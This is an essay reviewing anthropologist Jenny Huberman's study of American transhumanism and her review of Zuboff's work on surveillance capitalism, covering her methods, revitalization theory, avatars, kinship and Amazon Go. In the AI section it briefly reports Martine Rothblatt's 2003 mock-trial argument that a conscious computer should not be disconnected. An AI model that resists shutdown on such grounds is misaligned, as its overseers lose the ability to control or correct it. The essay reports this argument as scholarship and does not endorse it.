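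James Hughes, a sociologist and leading transhumanist, answered Huberman's many emails about the transhumanist community in the United States. She thanks him and warns that he may disagree with some of the book. Hughes was not a neutral guide, since he wants the movement to be more democratic and less dominated by libertarians.

For much of the rest, Huberman relied on what transhumanists had published or said in public, including books, blogs, discussion forums and TED talks. In "A Note on Methods", at the end of her introduction, she gives several reasons for this:

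- Transhumanists don't live together in one place. They meet at conferences and other events, and much of the American movement developed online.
- Some of the most prominent ones were very difficult to reach.
- She wanted an overview of everything transhumanists hoped to change, and long fieldwork on one project would not have provided it.
- It is hard to say who counts as a transhumanist. Many scientists work on technologies that the movement promotes without identifying with it, so she concentrated on people who used the name for themselves.

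Nobody knows how many such people there are. Huberman cites an estimate by the sociologist William Sims Bainbridge of between 10,000 and 25,000 worldwide.

These reasons are sensible, but they left her with uneven evidence. She could question body hackers in person, many of whom have little money and reject the idea that science should require "laboratories and large bank accounts". For billionaires and celebrity scientists, she had to depend mostly on published interviews and their own writing. But Robert Geraci, whom she cites, argues that well-known futurists write popular science partly to attract public attention and research funding. These books are good evidence of the future their authors want to promote, but weaker evidence of what they privately believe or do. In Banaras, Huberman knew some of the children well enough to recognize when a story about school fees was false. She had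 no comparable way to check what Ray Kurzweil, the futurist who joined Google, wrote about himself.

Huberman acknowledges that colleagues who did long fieldwork, including Farman, Valentine and Anya Bernstein, will learn things she could not. She places her book closer to the work of James Frazer and E. B. Tylor, who compared societies from their libraries in the nineteenth century, than to that of Bronislaw Malinowski, who insisted on living with the people he studied. She cites Farman's complaint that few people who wrote about transhumanism had spent much time alongside transhumanists, and replies that research is anthropological because of its comparative question, not its method. Otherwise, she says, many sociologists, political scientists and journalists should call themselves anthropologists too.

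That is a good answer to anyone who doubts that the book is anthropology, but it doesn't address Farman's practical point that people who spend time with a group learn things the group doesn't publish. The University of Bergen's *Advisory Board* page lists both Huberman and Farman as advisers to a study of scientific attempts at immortality, along with Jon Bialecki and a Harvard professor who researches aging.

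## What did she conclude about transhumanists and the technology industry?

Huberman concluded that transhumanists want to leave the human condition behind but still ask old human questions, such as what happens after death, what makes a life good, and who counts as a person or a relative. She calls their plan to live forever in software "a classically human endeavor". Their answers are less traditional, and she traces many of them to the American economy in which the movement developed. This link to the economy leads into her next subject, technology companies.

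### Transhumanism as a revitalization movement

Anthony Wallace expected revitalization movements (organized efforts to build a more satisfying culture) to arise from social stress. American transhumanism doesn't fit easily because it took shape in southern California in the late 1980s and early 1990s, during a technology boom. Huberman traces the stress to the Cold War, when Americans lived for decades with the threat of nuclear war. She argues that this threat led evangelical Christians to put their hope in faith and the return of Christ, while transhumanists put theirs in science and free enterprise. Each group then hardened its position in reaction to the other.

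Huberman offers little testimony from early transhumanists that fear of nuclear war influenced them. One of her main examples of evangelical hostility is a book by Stephen Quayle that warned of monstrous mixtures of humans, animals and machines. It came out in 2003, long after the Cold War ended.

Her history of the movement follows Wallace's six phases:

1. Mazeway reformulation. "Mazeway" is Wallace's word for a shared picture of the world and how to live in it. In his model, one visionary proposes a new mazeway, often after a dream or revelation. Transhumanism had several visionaries, including the roboticist Hans Moravec and the futurist F. M. Esfandiary, who renamed himself FM-2030. Many of them got their ideas from science fiction.
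2. Communication. The visionary's followers spread the message. Max More and the lawyer Tom Morrow did this through a magazine, an email list and the Extropy Institute, which they founded in 1992. Both had changed their surnames to show their commitment to a better future.
3. Organization. In 1998 Nick Bostrom and another philosopher, David Pearce, founded the World Transhumanist Association to bring the various groups together. Bostrom wanted a more academically respectable movement, without the "cultishness" that critics saw in its early meetings.
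4. Adaptation. The movement changes its message to win over the public. After September 11 and the financial crash of 2008, transhumanists became less confident about progress. Their 1998 declaration had warned against technophobia, but the 2009 version acknowledged that new technologies could destroy most or all of what people value. In 2008 the association renamed itself Humanity+.
5. Cultural transformation. Most of the population accepts the new way of life. This has not happened, though Huberman thinks transhumanist ideas have spread far beyond the people who use the name.
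6. Routinization. The new way of life becomes normal. Huberman says it would be premature to claim this too.

Transhumanism had therefore gone through four of the six phases, and Huberman thinks it may be too early to say whether it is a revitalization movement. The second, third and fourth phases fit it well, but they would also fit many charities and political parties, which advertise, recruit members and moderate their message.

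The first phase is more informative because transhumanism fits it badly. Its founders were mostly affluent, well-educated white men, while the prophets of other such movements have often been poor or oppressed. Huberman explains this with the anthropologist David Aberle's argument that people feel deprived when they have less than they believe they can expect. Someone who seriously expects technology to defeat death may feel cheated by an ordinary lifespan.

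### Ancestors and avatars

Huberman compares transhumanist plans to live on as avatars with the ways people in other societies become ancestors. The avatars might be robots, laboratory-grown bodies or figures in a virtual world, each run by a copied mind. In many societies the dead do not become ancestors automatically. The anthropologist Meyer Fortes found that among the Tallensi of northern Ghana, a man needed a son to become an ancestor. The Bara of Madagascar compare the necessary rituals to childbirth, and believe that if the rituals fail, the living will become infertile.

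| | Ancestors | Avatars |
|---|---|---|
| What matters most | Kinship | Individual freedom and the survival of intelligence |
| Who does the work | Relatives, as a duty | The individual, by choice |
| What survives | A soul, a spirit or a social position | The mind, as a pattern of information |
| Stories behind the practice | Myths about the first ancestors | Science fiction |
| The past | A resource for the future | Mostly something to leave behind |
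| Contact with the living | Resumes after a separation | Continues almost without a break |
| Where the dead are | In particular places | In cyberspace or outer space |

The comparison of myth with science fiction has some basis in fact. Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who runs an organization devoted to copying minds, told the writer Mark O'Connell that Arthur C. Clarke's novel *The City and the Stars* had shaped his interest in the idea. In the novel, a central computer stores the citizens' minds and later gives them new bodies.

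The biggest practical difference concerns grief. The Sora of eastern India talk to a dead relative through a shaman until the relative dies a second time, becomes a butterfly and can no longer speak to them. Huberman thinks rituals of separation help mourners adjust to life without the person. An avatar would never have to leave, and she suspects that this would change how people grieve, but she doesn't try to predict how.

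Huberman may exaggerate the independence of avatars. A mindclone would need somebody to maintain its software and pay for its electricity. Martine Rothblatt expects companies to gather the data people have left online and sell it back to them for their mindfiles. The dead would then depend on a business as well as, or instead of, their relatives.

Huberman ends the comparison by arguing that thinking of a person as a pattern of information takes as much symbolic imagination as thinking of one as a soul. This is a good reply to transhumanists who believe they have replaced religion with facts.

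### Happiness and family

The other chapters are similar. In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, published online in 1995, Pearce proposed using genetic engineering and other technologies to abolish suffering in all sentient life. Moods would still vary, so people would keep their motivation and judgment, but even their worst moods would be pleasant. Huberman points out that many societies find value in suffering. Pashtun women on the border of Pakistan and Afghanistan, for example, gain honor by enduring hardship gracefully. She also notices that Pearce's happy posthumans would be efficient, productive and always expanding into new territory, which makes them sound well suited to contemporary capitalism.

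On kinship, she starts with David Schneider's 1968 study of American families, which found that Americans define relatives by blood and marriage. Some transhumanists expect both to matter less. Zoltan Istvan, the Transhumanist Party's 2016 presidential candidate, predicts that one person will be able to have a child alone, using eggs and sperm made from skin cells. James Hughes and George Dvorsky imagine small groups of adults signing contracts to raise children together. Huberman expects kinship to survive these changes, since people have always found different ways of making relatives.

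### Artificial intelligence

In her discussion of artificial intelligence (AI), Huberman compares transhumanists with the Ojibwa, whom Irving Hallowell studied in Canada in the 1930s. The Ojibwa thought of bears, thunder and the sun as persons, ranked persons by their power, and worried constantly about whether the powerful ones meant to help or harm them. Huberman argues that transhumanists also expect to share the world with nonhuman persons, but rank them by intelligence.

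She describes several transhumanist forecasts without endorsing any of them. Ray Kurzweil believes that humans will merge with machines and that intelligence will eventually spread throughout the universe. Bostrom warns that our fate could depend on a superintelligent machine, as the fate of gorillas now depends on us. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky hoped in 2001 that careful design could make such a machine friendly. Francis Heylighen, of the Global Brain Institute, expects that a benevolent intelligence distributed across people and computers will solve all our problems.

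Huberman argues that these expectations have made transhumanists more anxious. They started out believing in impersonal natural laws that science could master, but as they began to imagine machines with intentions, they worried more about defending themselves, as the Ojibwa had.

The similarity is real, but unlike Ojibwa hunters with the thunder, AI researchers design the machine and can test and change it while building it, so they have options besides winning its favor. Huberman's best example of somebody trying to win favor is Kurzweil's advice to be interesting in case we are living in a computer simulation, so that whoever runs it will not turn it off. That advice has little to do with AI that humans might build.

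She is more openly critical of how transhumanists talk about intelligence. She finds the concept elusive, and thinks they use it to rank people as well as machines. At first she was puzzled by how often their books quoted great thinkers, nearly all men. She came to see the quotations as a way for transhumanists to show they belong in such company.

She also takes seriously the legal claims some transhumanists make on behalf of machines that do not exist yet. At a mock trial in 2003, Rothblatt argued that a corporation should not be allowed to disconnect a conscious computer. Huberman thinks such arguments, like other products of the technological imagination, may help bring about the future they describe, though she doesn't say whether a computer could be conscious.

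### Who would benefit?

Transhumanists disagree about how society should organize and share this future. In Huberman's account, the most influential Americans in the movement are mostly white, highly educated men with libertarian views and careers in Silicon Valley. The billionaire investor Peter Thiel funded research on extending life and set up a fellowship that gives young people $100,000 to drop out of college and develop their ideas. Body hackers tend to favor socialist policies and want to share technology freely. Hughes and other "democratic transhumanists" want governments to make sure new technologies are safe and available to everyone.

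The groups overlap more than this suggests. A website called the Neurohacker Collective promotes shared research and expresses distrust of credentials, but describes itself as "mission centered, profit supported". The keynote speaker at the 2018 BDYHAX convention came from DARPA, the US military's research agency. He showed the audience of body hackers a prosthesis that let an injured soldier feel his girlfriend's hand, then suggested that ordinary people might also benefit from such devices.

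In her chapter on the economy, Huberman contrasts optimists such as the engineer Eric Drexler, who expect technology to end scarcity and produce "radical abundance", with Hughes, who thinks it will make inequality worse without political intervention.

Huberman shares the concern about inequality, but she worries less about who can afford an implant than about what people will come to expect of each other. Transhumanists say that everyone should be free to alter their body or leave it alone. She thinks they are sincere but underestimate social pressure. If enhancement becomes normal, people without it may seem inadequate. She calls such expectations "technonormativity".

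A legal right to refuse a memory implant would protect someone from a government that required one, but it might not help them get a job if employers preferred applicants with implants.

### Does the comparison explain the movement?

The book works well as a teaching text and as a corrective, the two uses for which Bialecki praised it, but neither use requires it to explain why transhumanism exists. People in most societies have hoped for some kind of life after death, but this does not explain why a few thousand people now hope to find it in a computer.

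Huberman explains transhumanism mainly through capitalism. She thinks the movement's enthusiasm for innovation, choice and individual effort reflects an economy that rewards them. This probably explains much of the movement's style, and why it found investors in Silicon Valley. It explains less well who joins, since evangelicals live in the same economy and many find transhumanism appalling. Huberman also notes that the movement had precursors in Russia in the mid-nineteenth century, so contemporary American capitalism can't be the source of the basic idea.

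The comparisons work better as description. A Tallensi man needs a son to become an ancestor, and a reader who knows this will notice how little an avatar's immortality seems to depend on other people.

### Surveillance capitalism

Huberman also wrote directly about the technology companies in the year her transhumanism book came out. In *What to Do with Surveillance Capitalism?*, Huberman (2020) reviewed Shoshana Zuboff's 2019 book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* for the magazine *Anthropology Now*. She compared reading it to discovering Karl Marx's *Capital* as a graduate student.

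Zuboff argues that companies such as Google profit from data about behavior, much as Marx argued that factory owners profited from work they did not pay for. Google at first used people's search records to improve its service. After the dot-com crash it began using the leftover data, which Zuboff calls "behavioral surplus", to sell advertising, and its revenue rose from $347 million in 2002 to $3.2 billion in 2004. Companies then looked for more data in people's cars and homes. According to Zuboff, their final aim is to influence what people do next, because advertisers will pay more for a reliable result.

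Huberman accepts this analysis. She describes the exchange as "negative reciprocity", the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins's term for trying to get something valuable while giving as little as possible in return. But she disagrees with Zuboff's claim that surveillance capitalism threatens human nature. Following Marx, she thinks people produce their own nature and that it changes with the economy. She therefore expects surveillance capitalism to transform human nature, as earlier kinds of capitalism did, without destroying it.

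The disagreement matters less than it seems. Zuboff fears that young people who grow up on social media will be unable to form a self that does not depend on others' approval. If she is right, the loss would be serious whether we call it destruction or transformation. Huberman says she is "equally terrified" by what might happen.

Huberman's other criticisms of Zuboff are stronger. Zuboff says little about people too poor to be online, or about the hidden, low-paid workers who keep digital services running. She also relies on interviews and documents, so readers get little sense of what life in Silicon Valley is like. Huberman wants to know why technology executives reportedly keep their own children away from screens and buy land in New Zealand in case of disaster. These are good questions for an anthropologist who can get access to such people, though Huberman had found it hard to get access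 to elite transhumanists.

### Amazon Go and the appeal of convenience

When the review appeared, Huberman was already working on *The Spirit of Digital Capitalism*, her study of the ideologies that justify the digital economy by making it seem natural or fair.

One of her cases is Amazon Go, a chain of shops without checkouts that Amazon opened to the public in Seattle in 2018. Customers scanned an app at the entrance, took what they wanted and left. Cameras and sensors on the shelves tracked what they picked up, and Amazon charged their accounts automatically. The company promoted the shops as convenient because nobody had to wait in line.

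Convenience is an effective justification because customers did save time. But Amazon could also learn what they picked up and put back, which an ordinary cash register doesn't record, and it needed no cashiers. An advertisement about short lines encourages people to think about the few minutes they save rather than the data they provide or the jobs that disappear.

Whether this counts as negative reciprocity depends on how much the data is worth and how well customers understand the exchange. Some might happily accept it even if they understood it fully. In her review of Zuboff, Huberman mentions a possible remedy proposed by Hughes, the democratic transhumanist, and his coauthor Kevin LaGrandeur, which is to charge companies such as Google for using people's data. Amazon would then have to put a price on what it learned from its customers, and customers could decide whether skipping the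 line was worth it.
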